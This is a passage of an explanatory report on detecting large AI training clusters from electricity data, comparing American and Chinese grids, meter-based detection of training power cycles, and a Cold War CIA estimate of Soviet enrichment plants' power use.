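# Electricity use as evidence of large AI training clusters: market grids and state-owned grids compared

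## How a training cluster draws power and who records it

Monitoring electricity use is one proposed way to find out where companies and governments train large AI models. Training requires enormous amounts of computation and electricity, and in most cases a power company has to deliver that electricity and bill for it. A government that doubted another's declarations about AI could therefore study substations and grid statistics alongside satellite images and informants' reports. What it would learn depends on how much power training needs and who holds the records. The United States and China matter most here. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that 30 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centers would take about 5% of American power generation and 2.5% of Chinese, compared with 90% of British. Separate companies and public bodies run the American grid under outside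 regulators, while state companies run the Chinese one.

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Over weeks or months, thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers until its output fits a large body of data. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers install them in a training cluster, a set of chips networked closely enough to train one model, in one building or several. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or custom chips for the same job. Analysts express a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same peak performance.

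The power drawn by training clusters has grown fast. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by Epoch AI and the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, put the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 at 22 megawatts (MW) and the one that trained xAI's Grok 3, released two years later, at about 150 MW. By late 2026, the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knew of, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 MW of computing equipment.

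### From power plant to chip

Power plants feed a transmission grid, whose high-voltage lines carry electricity over long distances. Near the data center, a substation (a yard or building full of transformers and switches) lowers the voltage. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the path. Electricity travels around the site at 11,000 to 15,000 volts, more transformers bring it down to about 400 volts, and a power supply in each server rack converts it to direct current at 54 volts. An Nvidia rack with 72 recent chips takes more than 100 kilowatts (kW), about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center.

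Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, and removing the heat takes more electricity. Hence the difference between IT power, which the computing equipment draws, and facility power, which the whole site draws, including cooling, lighting and losses. Engineers call the ratio power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total facility energy ÷ IT equipment energy

Meier and colleagues give an industry average ratio of about 1.56, and 1.09 for Google's own sites, both averaged over time. To size a site at full load, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The chips get less than half of the total power. For a site with recent Nvidia hardware, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for networking and management equipment, and by 1.4 for the building, or 2.44 in all.

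A utility's meter at the edge of the site measures facility power. An analyst who counts chips, or infers the computing load from cooling equipment in a satellite image, estimates IT power first. For this reason alone, two accurate figures for the same data center can differ by 20% to 50%.

### From training compute to megawatts

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier runs at around 10^26 operations, and the largest run that Epoch AI lists, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. Two steps turn such a number into megawatts:

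chips = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

power = chips × power per chip

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. EPRI puts it at 30% to 40% for most large runs. It is this low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 H100s to finish in 100 days at 40% utilization. An H100 performs up to 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at that utilization each chip completes about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The H100 is rated at 700 watts, but a standard server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kW, or roughly 1.3 kW per chip, so the servers alone draw up to about 38 MW. Adding Epoch AI's 14% for other computing equipment gives 43 MW of IT power, and multiplying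 by a peak ratio of 1.2 to 1.4 gives 52 to 61 MW at the edge of the site.

The formula agrees fairly well with what is known of a real run. EPRI estimates that Grok 3 took 4 × 10^26 operations on at least 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, the formula gives a run of 117 days, and EPRI separately notes that frontier runs now last more than 100 days.

The table varies one assumption at a time. Unless a row states otherwise, the run lasts 100 days on H100s at 40% utilization.

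| Run | Chips | Server power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 290 | 0.38 MW | 0.5–0.6 MW |
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 38 MW | 52–61 MW |
| 10^27 operations | 290,000 | 380 MW | 520–610 MW |
| 10^26 in 50 days | 59,000 | 76 MW | 104–121 MW |
| 10^26 in 270 days | 11,000 | 14 MW | 19–22 MW |
| 10^26 at 30% utilization | 39,000 | 51 MW | 69–81 MW |
| 10^26 on Nvidia's newer B200 | 13,000 | 23 MW | 32–37 MW |

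A run of 10^24 operations draws an unremarkable amount of power, about what a large commercial building might use. A run of 10^27 on H100s would need about 430 MW of IT power, and each of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database has more than that.

Spreading a training run over a longer period reduces the power it draws but not the energy it uses. The 10^26 run uses about 91 gigawatt-hours in its servers whether it takes 50 days or 270, so a developer willing to take longer can use a smaller substation but will be billed for the same amount of electricity. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, since a developer who started later would have better chips and better methods. That limit is economic, and a government with a reason to hide a run might accept the delay.

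Chips also do more computation per watt each year. EPRI reports annual gains of 26% to 40% and uses 33% as its baseline, which would halve the 38 MW in under two and a half years. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could halve it again on paper, though EPRI doubts that developers would get the full benefit. The number of operations needed for a given level of ability is also falling, by about threefold a year according to an estimate cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on standard tests with around a tenth of the computation, and EPRI estimates that its training drew about 3 MW. Any fixed threshold in megawatts therefore becomes less useful over time, even though the record-setting runs draw more power every year.

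Estimating a training run's computation from its electricity use is harder than the reverse, partly because sites differ in efficiency. The New Carlisle site has more IT power than Colossus 2, the Memphis data center of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), but less computing capacity. It has about 1.27 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.85 kW at Colossus 2. Even if an outsider knows that a site drew 60 MW for 100 days, and all of it went into one training run, estimates of the run's computation can differ by a factor of four. With H100s, 16-bit arithmetic and a ratio of 1.4, the run comes to about 10^26 operations. With Colossus 2's efficiency, 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization and a ratio of 1.2, it comes to about 4 × 10^26.

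The run could also be split across several sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW. Six sites of that size could together do the 10^26 run, if the developer could link them well enough and accept some loss of efficiency.

### The records a cluster leaves

Who holds the evidence depends on how a country organizes its grid. In a market grid, separate companies or public bodies generate, carry and sell power under outside regulators and must publish some data. In the United States, the main example, state commissions regulate retail sales, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale trade, and regional operators balance supply and demand across many utilities' territories. In a state-owned grid, companies controlled by the national or provincial government own transmission and distribution. State Grid Corporation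 of China operates the network in most Chinese provinces, China Southern Power Grid covers five in the south, and a regional government company serves western Inner Mongolia.

The first traces appear before construction, when a developer acquires land and asks for a grid connection. In the United States, counties keep the land records, and the utility or regional operator holds the connection request. FERC generally counts a customer above 20 MW as a "large load". The 10^26 run exceeds that threshold in most versions of the table, but the 10^24 run does not in any of them. In China, the local government sells the right to use the land, and the grid company receives the connection request. Local authorities may also publish building and air-quality permits, but Epoch AI finds that practice varies across the United States and even more across the world.

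These early records produce many false alarms. Utility Dive reported about 474 GW of connection requests in Texas, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand, with some 90% of the requests coming from data centers. Experts think a substantial part is speculative or duplicated, since developers apply in several places for one project. The name on a request may also not identify who will use the building, because the developer may not learn this until late in the process, according to *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026) by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

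Substation construction is better evidence because it shows that someone has spent money. The utility, the customer and their contractors have the plans, and anyone who buys satellite images can watch the work. American substations are usually outdoors, while Chinese ones, Epoch AI notes, are often inside a rectangular building but can still be recognized by the cables coming out. A substation's rating limits how much power the site can draw from the grid, but the site may use much less. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of power capacity, based on substations, cooling equipment, chips and other sources, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building.

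Every substation needs transformers, which are often ordered before construction begins because large units take so long to make. The buyer and manufacturer know about the order, but outsiders see only what one of them chooses to publish. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' public statements and private paperwork could help expose hidden AI data centers. This is plausible for specialized cooling or server equipment, but transformers are weaker evidence because an aluminum smelter can use the same ones.

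Once the site is running, its meter produces the first record of actual consumption. The utility and the customer both have the readings, but data center operators guard them because, according to NERC, detailed consumption patterns could reveal a company's workloads and how efficiently it runs them. The readings also tend to be lower than the figures in the table, which assume full load, because sites use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. The meter also doesn't record behind-the-meter generation, which is power from a plant at or beside the site. Ostrovsky reports that developers short of grid connections have turned to on-site gas turbines, so a company that is simply in a hurry to build can leave the same gap in the readings as one that is deliberately hiding its consumption.

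Grid operators add up the demand of all customers in a region, and many in the United States publish the hourly total. Whether a cluster is visible in that total depends on how much other demand the region has. The 52 to 61 MW in the worked example is less than 0.1% of peak demand in Texas. The first xAI cluster in Memphis drew about 5% of the local utility's peak, according to EPRI.

National statistics are the least detailed of these records. China's National Energy Administration publishes monthly electricity consumption for the country and for broad sectors. Based on Epoch AI's comparison of 30 GW with Chinese power generation, a 60 MW cluster would be about one part in 20,000 of the national total, so a single training run won't be detectable. The growth of the whole industry might still show up in a narrow category such as internet data services, the closest that Chinese statistics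 come to data centers.

### Ownership, knowledge and disclosure

Who owns the wires, what the operator knows about a customer, and what outsiders are told are separate questions. Calling the American grid open and the Chinese grid closed would conflate them.

Many American utilities are publicly owned, including the city-owned one that serves xAI in Memphis, so "market grid" describes the system as a whole and not every company in it. Regulatory authority is also divided. According to the law firm White & Case, when FERC issued orders on large loads in 2026, it addressed the six regional operators and expressly declined to claim new jurisdiction over the connection of such customers.

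By default, a grid operator knows only what the meter records. NERC finds that American utilities cannot observe the different kinds of load inside a data center. Most data centers also fall outside its registry, so its standards do not require them to report anything. The Texas grid operator was still drafting a standard information request for large customers when Utility Dive reported on it. A Chinese grid company's meter measures the same quantity, so its readings are no better for identifying a training run. Training draws power unevenly, but this pattern does not prove that a customer is training a model. State ownership might make it easier for the government to demand an explanation from the customer, though an American regulator with the necessary statutory authority could also demand one.

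Disclosure depends on the law and on the operator's willingness. A national government can usually get its own utilities' records, but a foreign government cannot. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, lists the need for the utility's cooperation as a limit on power monitoring between adversaries. This limit applies to a private American utility as much as to State Grid. In practice, they differ in how much information becomes public without the operator's help, through permits, regulators' files and the local press.

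Outsiders can know more than the utility about a site that runs on its own gas turbines. Such a site may barely register on the utility's meter, but in the United States the turbines require an air-quality permit, and the application often lists the equipment, the number of buildings planned and the owner. Epoch AI used documents like these and satellite images to estimate in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are American. Even where Epoch AI has measured a site's power well, it often cannot tell which company is using the chips.

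## Whether a meter can tell training from other loads

A power reading does not show what the chips are doing. The same servers can train a model, answer users' questions with a finished one (inference) or simulate the weather. Several groups have tested whether power readings can still distinguish training from other work, and their results depend mostly on how often the meter takes a reading.

### What a server draws while it trains

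*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power drawn by a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The manufacturer rates the server at 10.2 kW, the figure used in the earlier estimate of 38 MW for a run of 10^26 operations. The researchers trained an image classifier twice, once with small batches and once with large ones (a batch is the set of images processed in each step). They then trained a model built on Meta's Llama 2 13B to answer questions about pictures. They also ran a stress test, which does arithmetic only to load the processors, to find an upper limit on power draw.

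| Activity | Median power | Average GPU load | Energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | – | – |
| Image classifier, 512 images per step | 4.68 kW | 36% | 123 kWh |
| Image classifier, 4,096 images per step | 6.26 kW | 77% | 30 kWh |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.92 kW | 93% | 62 kWh |
| Stress test | 8.43 kW | 100% | 10.5 kWh |

The server peaked at about 8.4 kW, 18% below its rating, even with the GPUs almost fully loaded. At the Llama median of 7.92 kW, the servers for the 10^26 run would draw 29 MW instead of 38, and the whole site 40 to 46 MW instead of 52 to 61. This correction comes from a single server, so it may not apply exactly to a cluster in which thousands of servers wait for one another.

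Power draw does not reliably distinguish training from other loads. Training drew between 4.68 and 7.92 kW, and the stress test, which trained nothing, drew more. Total energy is no more reliable, because training the same classifier used four times as much energy with small batches as with large ones. Latif and colleagues recorded power once a minute, which is too slow to show the feature that distinguishes large training runs.

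### Why a training cluster's power rises and falls

A large training run proceeds in steps. In each step, every chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then pool their results so that every copy of the model gets the same update, and none can start the next step until this exchange is complete. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that a GPU draws close to its rated power while it computes and can fall close to idle during the exchange. The cycle takes from under a second to tens of seconds. In the paper's recordings of a large job on H100s, most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second (Hz).

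The swings are large because the chips work in sync. If 10,000 servers each vary their draw by 1 kW in unison, the site's draw varies by 10 MW. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the site's draw typically varies by only about 0.1 MW, because the variation grows with the square root of the number of servers. An ordinary data center is close to the second case because its servers work on unrelated jobs. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* illustrates this with maps of power use across a cluster. In a webinar for grid engineers, the CIGRE US National Committee (2025) described cloud data centers as nearly constant loads and training sites as highly variable ones.

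This is a safety problem for a utility. Power lines and generators have natural frequencies, and a load that varies at one of those frequencies can build up an oscillation. Choukse and colleagues describe how a faulty generating unit in Florida set off such an oscillation in January 2019 with a disturbance of about 200 MW. The oscillation stopped only when the unit went offline. Training jobs could cause a larger disturbance, since their power draw can swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts.

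NERC warns in *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a voluntary guideline for utilities and their customers, that large loads can change by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. It notes that most models for planning the power supply work in steps of an hour or a minute, so they miss changes within a minute. It also lists oscillations from large loads among the risks grid operators have already observed. In March, Behr reported in *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks* (2026) that NERC was moving to draft standards for large AI sites.

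These worries are leading to faster metering on the grid. The guideline calls for real-time measurements from large customers, and at least one American utility already goes further. Evergy, which serves parts of Missouri, now requires high-speed monitoring devices at large customers' sites, according to *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony* (Eubanks, 2025), a filing by the state regulator's staff. Evergy wants to measure disturbances to its network, but such a device could also record a training cycle if it stores readings often enough.

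### At the chip, at the site and on the bill

The most detailed readings come from the chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy using measurements that Nvidia GPUs report, such as temperature, memory use and power. A utility does not have these measurements, and its best substitute is a fast meter on the cable that supplies the site.

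Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this with simulated data, because operators keep measurements of whole facilities private. They based their training loads on a model from Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, and wrote their own model of inference. The simulated training runs repeat 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and their power drops by about 30% during each exchange. Each test used five minutes of readings from a data center whose main job, with 90% of the computing power, was either training or inference. Eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background in both cases. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.)

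Real training runs do not repeat at a perfectly steady frequency, because one overheated chip or congested link slows the whole run. A simple test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of steady runs but only 23% once the frequency drifted by about 0.4 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues therefore cut the record into overlapping 16-second pieces, measured the strength of each frequency in each piece, and searched for a strong frequency that changed only gradually from one piece to the next. They set the threshold so that 1% of the inference records would trigger a false alarm. Their method caught every training run with up to 0.4 Hz of drift, and 96% of those with the most drift they tried.

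Detection depends on how often the meter takes readings. It stayed near 100% at two or more readings a second, fell to 33% at one a second, and was no better than chance at one every two seconds. Averaging also reduces detection. The method caught 94% of the runs when each reading was the mean of the previous half-second, but only 32% when it was the mean of the previous full second, because a cycle that lasts about a second then averages out to the same value every time. Two readings a second were enough only because the simulated meter did not filter out fast variation. A meter that did would need about 3.4 readings a second.

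At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period, a site that only ran inference would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues also combined all the periods of a day into a single decision, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run.

Grid operators collect readings about once a second from many substations. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, asked whether such data could be used to tell that several sites were working on one training job. They simulated a grid with three AI data centers of 200 to 250 MW, all under common control, and calculated how closely the three loads moved together over the previous 30 seconds. Their alarm went off in 52% of the periods with synchronized load and in 20.8% of the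 normal ones. There were 102 synchronized periods and 668 normal ones, so at those rates about 139 of 192 alarms were false.

Even these figures may overstate how well the method works. Chaudhary and colleagues defined a synchronized period using the same correlations that the alarm uses. In their simulation, power also jumps when the chips exchange data, whereas Choukse and colleagues saw power fall during these exchanges in real clusters.

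Billing data are even less frequent, with a reading every 15 minutes, every hour or every month. If a site alternates between 100 MW for 0.7 seconds and 70 MW for 0.3 seconds for weeks, an hourly meter records an average of 91 MW every hour. A factory with a constant load of 91 MW produces the same readings, so no analysis of the hourly figures can distinguish the two.

| Readings | What they can show | Result |
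|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry, every second | Type of work on each chip | 98.2% accuracy on real hardware (Rahman and Tajdari) |
| Site meter, at least twice a second | The training cycle | 96% to 100% of runs, 1% false alarms, simulated (Kimpson and colleagues) |
| Site meter, once a second | Traces of the cycle | 33% of runs, 1% false alarms, simulated (Kimpson and colleagues) |
| Three substations, once a second | Sites moving together | 52% of periods, 20.8% false alarms, simulated (Chaudhary and colleagues) |
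| Billing meter, 15 minutes to a month | Total energy, daily and seasonal pattern | The cycle averages out |

### How smoothing weakens the signal

Grid operators want to eliminate the power swings, but doing so would also remove the signal a meter could use to identify training. Choukse and colleagues examined three remedies. Their software, Firefly, gives a GPU extra arithmetic whenever its activity drops, which keeps its power use up while the chips exchange data. It slowed training by less than 5%, but the extra arithmetic wastes electricity. The second remedy is a minimum power level, which newer Nvidia GPUs can maintain. In a simulation based on the recorded H100 job, a minimum of 90% of rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. The third is energy storage in each server rack, which charges while the chips exchange data and discharges while they compute. Storage costs more to install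 but avoids wasting energy on extra arithmetic.

Companies are already adopting ways to smooth the power draw of AI training. Oracle runs smoothing software on real training jobs, according to its paper *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, and Nvidia builds energy storage into its GB300 racks. Oracle says the smoothing features in some newer Nvidia racks last one to two years, depending on use, but Choukse and colleagues consider the expected life of the feature in the earlier GB200 reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five-year life.

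Partial smoothing may do little to hide training from someone watching the meter. Even with Nvidia's minimum power draw at its highest setting, a GPU's draw can still vary by at least 20% of its rated power. Kimpson and colleagues simulated equipment between the chips and the meter that suppressed variation near the training frequency. Suppressing half of that variation lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. When the equipment suppressed 90% or more at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, the rate fell to between 45% and 63%.

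A battery large enough to absorb the whole swing in power draw would flatten the load at the site meter, a case that Kimpson and colleagues discuss but did not simulate. A second meter between the battery and the chips would still show the cycle, but a utility has no obvious reason to install one there. A flat reading at the site meter is therefore weak evidence that nobody is training inside, and it will become weaker as smoothing equipment becomes standard.

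### Training and inference

Servers running inference usually do not vary their power use in step, because requests arrive at unpredictable times, servers add and drop them continually, and separate groups of servers do not wait for one another. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that training causes repeated power fluctuations across whole facilities and that inference does not. An inference site's power use may still vary considerably. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, inference fluctuated more than training within the range of frequencies they searched, but the fluctuations were not concentrated at any one frequency. They chose the size of those fluctuations themselves and have not checked their inference model against measurements, so the 96% figure could change considerably at a real site.

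Some inference does run in regular cycles. A company that tests a new model on a large set of questions may send them through in equal batches, and servers that only read in users' prompts can show a similar pattern. Kimpson and colleagues expect that their method could flag both as training. Even a GPU's power controller can produce a regular cycle, which they measured at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz on a single older chip. Training could also go undetected. Choukse and colleagues urge developers to explore training methods in which the chips do not all wait for each other, for the sake of the grid. These methods have so far reduced accuracy somewhat, but a run that used them would lack the common cycle.

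The cycle also does not identify the model or the size of the run. In the simulations, the cycle repeats 0.3 to 0.7 times a second during fine-tuning and 0.5 to 1.5 times a second during full training, so a 0.6 Hz cycle fits either. Analysts still have to estimate the number of operations from total energy use, with the fourfold uncertainty described earlier.

Without fast readings, training is hard to tell apart from running a model for users, because both can use the same chips at the same site and draw similar amounts of power. A chatbot with users in one region is probably busiest while they are awake, and hourly data might show this. A site that served several continents, or filled the quiet hours with batch work, would not have this daily pattern.

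### Finding data centers among other customers

Billing data might still help with the easier task of identifying which customers are data centers. Wang, Han and Wei (2025), who also propose that Chinese data centers register with the grid, write in *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* that classifiers can tell data centers from other types of building with more than 85% to 90% accuracy. The idea is reasonable because a data center uses a lot of power for its size and its use varies little between day and night, while use in an office or a shopping mall follows the hours of the people in it.

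The 85% to 90% figure is best treated as a guess, because neither of the two studies that Wang and colleagues cite for it compared a data center with an office building or a factory. In *Power Data Classification*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2016) identified which of 13 kinds of program a server was running, such as counting words, sorting data or serving web pages, from power readings taken every three seconds over ten-minute stretches. An established method was right 84% of the time, their own method 90%, and a combination of their method with a neural network 93%. In *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power*, Karimi and Arab (2020) used sound recorded in a server room to sort a server's power use into four levels.

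Utilities have enough data to try to distinguish training from other loads. *Massively Digitized Power Grid* (2022) describes a project that sorted about 490,000 non-residential meters into groups, initially 100, using twelve weeks of 15-minute readings. One reason for such work is that a new business can move into a building and use power quite differently without the utility knowing. The sorting groups customers with similar usage, but someone still has to find out what the customers in each group do.

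Some industrial loads are hard to distinguish from AI training. Aluminum smelters and many chemical plants also run day and night at a steady load. Bitcoin mines resemble training clusters even more closely because they too are buildings full of computers and, as ESIG (the Energy Systems Integration Group) points out, can also change their demand within seconds.

### When most of the flagged sites are innocent

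Suppose a country has 5,000 large customers with flat loads and 20 of them are training clusters, a base rate of 0.4%. A classifier that flags 90% of the clusters and clears 90% of the other customers would flag 18 clusters and 498 other customers. Only 18 of the 516 flagged sites, or 3.5%, would be training clusters.

The general formula is

share of flagged sites that are clusters = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

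where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate. The table keeps the 20 clusters and changes the other numbers.

| Sites tested | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Clusters flagged | Others flagged | Clusters as share of flagged sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 flat loads | 90% | 10% | 18 | 498 | 3.5% |
| 5,000 flat loads | 90% | 1% | 18 | 50 | 27% |
| 5,000 flat loads | 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 5 | 78% |
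| 200 known data centers | 90% | 10% | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| 200 known data centers | 96% | 1% | 19 | 2 | 91% |

When clusters are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 90% to 100% in the first row would find two more clusters but leave all 498 false alarms. A single accuracy figure can also mislead, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 99.6% of the 5,000 sites and would find no clusters.

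A different kind of evidence, such as satellite images, would help more than running the same classifier again next month, because a smelter that resembles a data center in March will probably still resemble one in April. Satellite images can show whether a site has the cooling equipment of a data center. If they reduced the 5,000 candidates to 200, half of the classifier's flags would be correct. The last row uses the rates that Kimpson and colleagues obtained for a fast meter. That result would require such a meter at all 200 data centers and a method that works as well on real sites as on simulated ones.

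Even the first row could help a government decide where to look next, since it cuts the list from 5,000 sites to 516 and loses only two clusters. But it requires readings from all 5,000 customers. State Grid would already have most of those readings for China, while an American agency would have to collect them from many separate utilities, and a foreign government would normally have neither set.

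## Soviet uranium enrichment and the Urals power grid

In the late 1950s, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried to measure the Soviet Union's secret program to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons in the Urals by its electricity use. The program ran on a state-owned grid whose plants, lines and customers were all classified. Without any meter readings, the CIA estimated the power supply of the main enrichment plant to within about 10%. The plant then began switching to a technology that needed far less electricity, and American analysts missed the change.

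### Why enrichment needed so much electricity

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to exploit the small difference in mass. In gaseous diffusion, the method of the first large plants, compressors push uranium hexafluoride gas through porous membranes. A molecule with uranium-235 weighs 349 atomic mass units and one with uranium-238 weighs 352, so the lighter molecules move slightly faster and pass through slightly more often. At best, one pass multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by

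√(352 ÷ 349) ≈ 1.0043

Getting from 0.7% to 90% therefore takes about 1,700 passes in a row even in theory, and compressors have to drive the gas through each one. The Soviet process used about 600,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for each kilogram of 90% enriched uranium. At 20 kg per warhead, each warhead took 12 gigawatt-hours, about an eighth of what the servers use in the 10^26 training run described earlier.

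### A photograph of a control room

*The Decryption of a Picture* (1967) is an account of the CIA's work by Henry Lowenhaupt, who belonged to the agency's Nuclear Energy Division. The division wanted to know the plants' power consumption because a plant's output is proportional to it. Lowenhaupt's colleague Charles Reeves had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston for the local power company. They were interested in three sites: the diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk (now Novouralsk), the plutonium complex at Kyshtym, and a closed complex near Nizhnyaya Tura whose purpose they did not know.

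CIA economists were working on the same question. They estimated how much electricity the region generated, subtracted what towns and ordinary factories used, and attributed the remainder to the atomic plants. Errors in either estimate carried over into the remainder, so a 10% error in 5,000 MW of ordinary demand would change the answer by 500 MW. Reeves worked instead from the lines and generators that served each site. Managers doubted that the two methods, even combined, would give reliable figures.

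In August 1958, Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a picture from the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* of the room in Sverdlovsk where dispatchers ran the Urals grid. A board on the wall had a diagram of power stations, lines and substations. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and someone had cropped the picture. Neither man knew whether the board covered one city or the whole region, or whether the dots on it were switches or transformers. Counting transformers would give a fair idea of the power passing through each substation, but if the dots were switches, Reeves would have to calculate it from the network as a whole.

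Reeves started in the lower left corner of the board, where there was an unusually long rectangle. Its connections matched a Soviet trade journal's diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station, which had 24 small generators. The Soviets had also reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk. Reeves followed these lines across the board to the substation, then followed another line to the South Urals power station. The rectangle for that station had eight symbols that looked like generators, and a British delegation had seen eight generators there in 1957. The delegation had seen five at another station, which also matched the board. Reeves concluded that the board covered the whole Urals network, with south on the right, but included only lines of 110 kilovolts and above.

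He needed about five more months to work out the rest. He recalled using 103 items from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports by visiting delegations, 11 by returned prisoners of war and perhaps 25 local photographs. He treated a plan for expanding the region's power supply, published in a 1948 journal, as a blueprint for the atomic industry. Balloon cameras had also photographed the strips cleared through the forest for power lines.

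The picture did not show the most important lines, which ran from the Nizhnyaya Tura power station to the enrichment plant. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals mentioned a 102-mile line, opened in 1951, from that station "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. A balloon recovered in Iceland had photographed the route, which bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. Lowenhaupt and Reeves took this to mean that the power station existed only to supply the two atomic sites. Reeves counted seven 110-kilovolt and three 220-kilovolt lines into Verkh Neyvinsk. He gave his estimates in April 1959.

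| Site | Estimated power | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW ± 15% | About 10% too high, judging by photographs from a U-2 spy plane in July 1959 |
| Kyshtym | 150 MW ± 30% | None from that flight, because of cloud |
| Nizhnyaya Tura | Up to 100 MW | Substations as Reeves expected; the site made and stored nuclear weapons |

The figure for Verkh Neyvinsk is close to the 1,037 MW of computing equipment at Amazon's New Carlisle site. Photographs cannot measure electricity use, so the 10% is the difference between Reeves's estimate and a better-informed estimate, as reported by an admiring colleague. But the U-2 photographs also showed substations much like those Reeves had deduced, and confirmed that he had correctly identified the dots as switches.

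### What the power figures left open

Reeves was looking for the power supply to places the CIA already knew or suspected were atomic sites, which is much easier than picking out a few training clusters among thousands of large customers. A later study started with unexplained electricity and had less success. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) put the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW. Analysts searched aircraft and satellite photographs of an area south of Sverdlovsk for new industries that might account for so much power but found none, though clouds hid much of the area. Near Arti, two probable power lines disappeared under cloud. The analysts had slight evidence of a chemical industry there but thought the electricity might serve an unknown purpose.

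Even a good estimate of a site's power did not show what the site did. Bukharin writes in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* (2004) that the complex near Nizhnyaya Tura enriched uranium until the late 1950s and then switched to assembling and dismantling warheads. By 1959, American intelligence knew that the site existed, but it learned the site's function only later.

Power use also did not reliably indicate a plant's output. Bukharin writes that by 1965 American analysts had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the diffusion plants, but their estimates of efficiency, and therefore of production, were very uncertain. Later figures give an idea of the possible error. If Verkh Neyvinsk drew 900 MW all year and used 600,000 kWh per kilogram, it could have made about 13 tons of 90% enriched uranium annually. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium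 Production in Russia*, estimates the plant's capacity at 0.9 million separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year at the end of 1957 and 1.8 million in 1962. At his figure of about 210 SWU per kilogram, that is between 4 and 9 tons a year. An analyst with the right power figure and the wrong efficiency could have overestimated production by a factor of 1.5 to 3, not much less than the fourfold uncertainty in estimating an AI training run from its electricity.

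### Centrifuges and the disappearing signal

A gas centrifuge spins a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride at high speed. The heavier molecules collect near the wall and the lighter ones near the axis, and small scoops draw off the two streams. One machine separates only a little, so plants connect many in cascades, but each step separates far more than a pass through a membrane does. The machine also needs little power once it is up to speed. *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin, 2004) describes a Soviet design that turned on a thin needle at the bottom and had a magnetic bearing at the top, which kept friction low.

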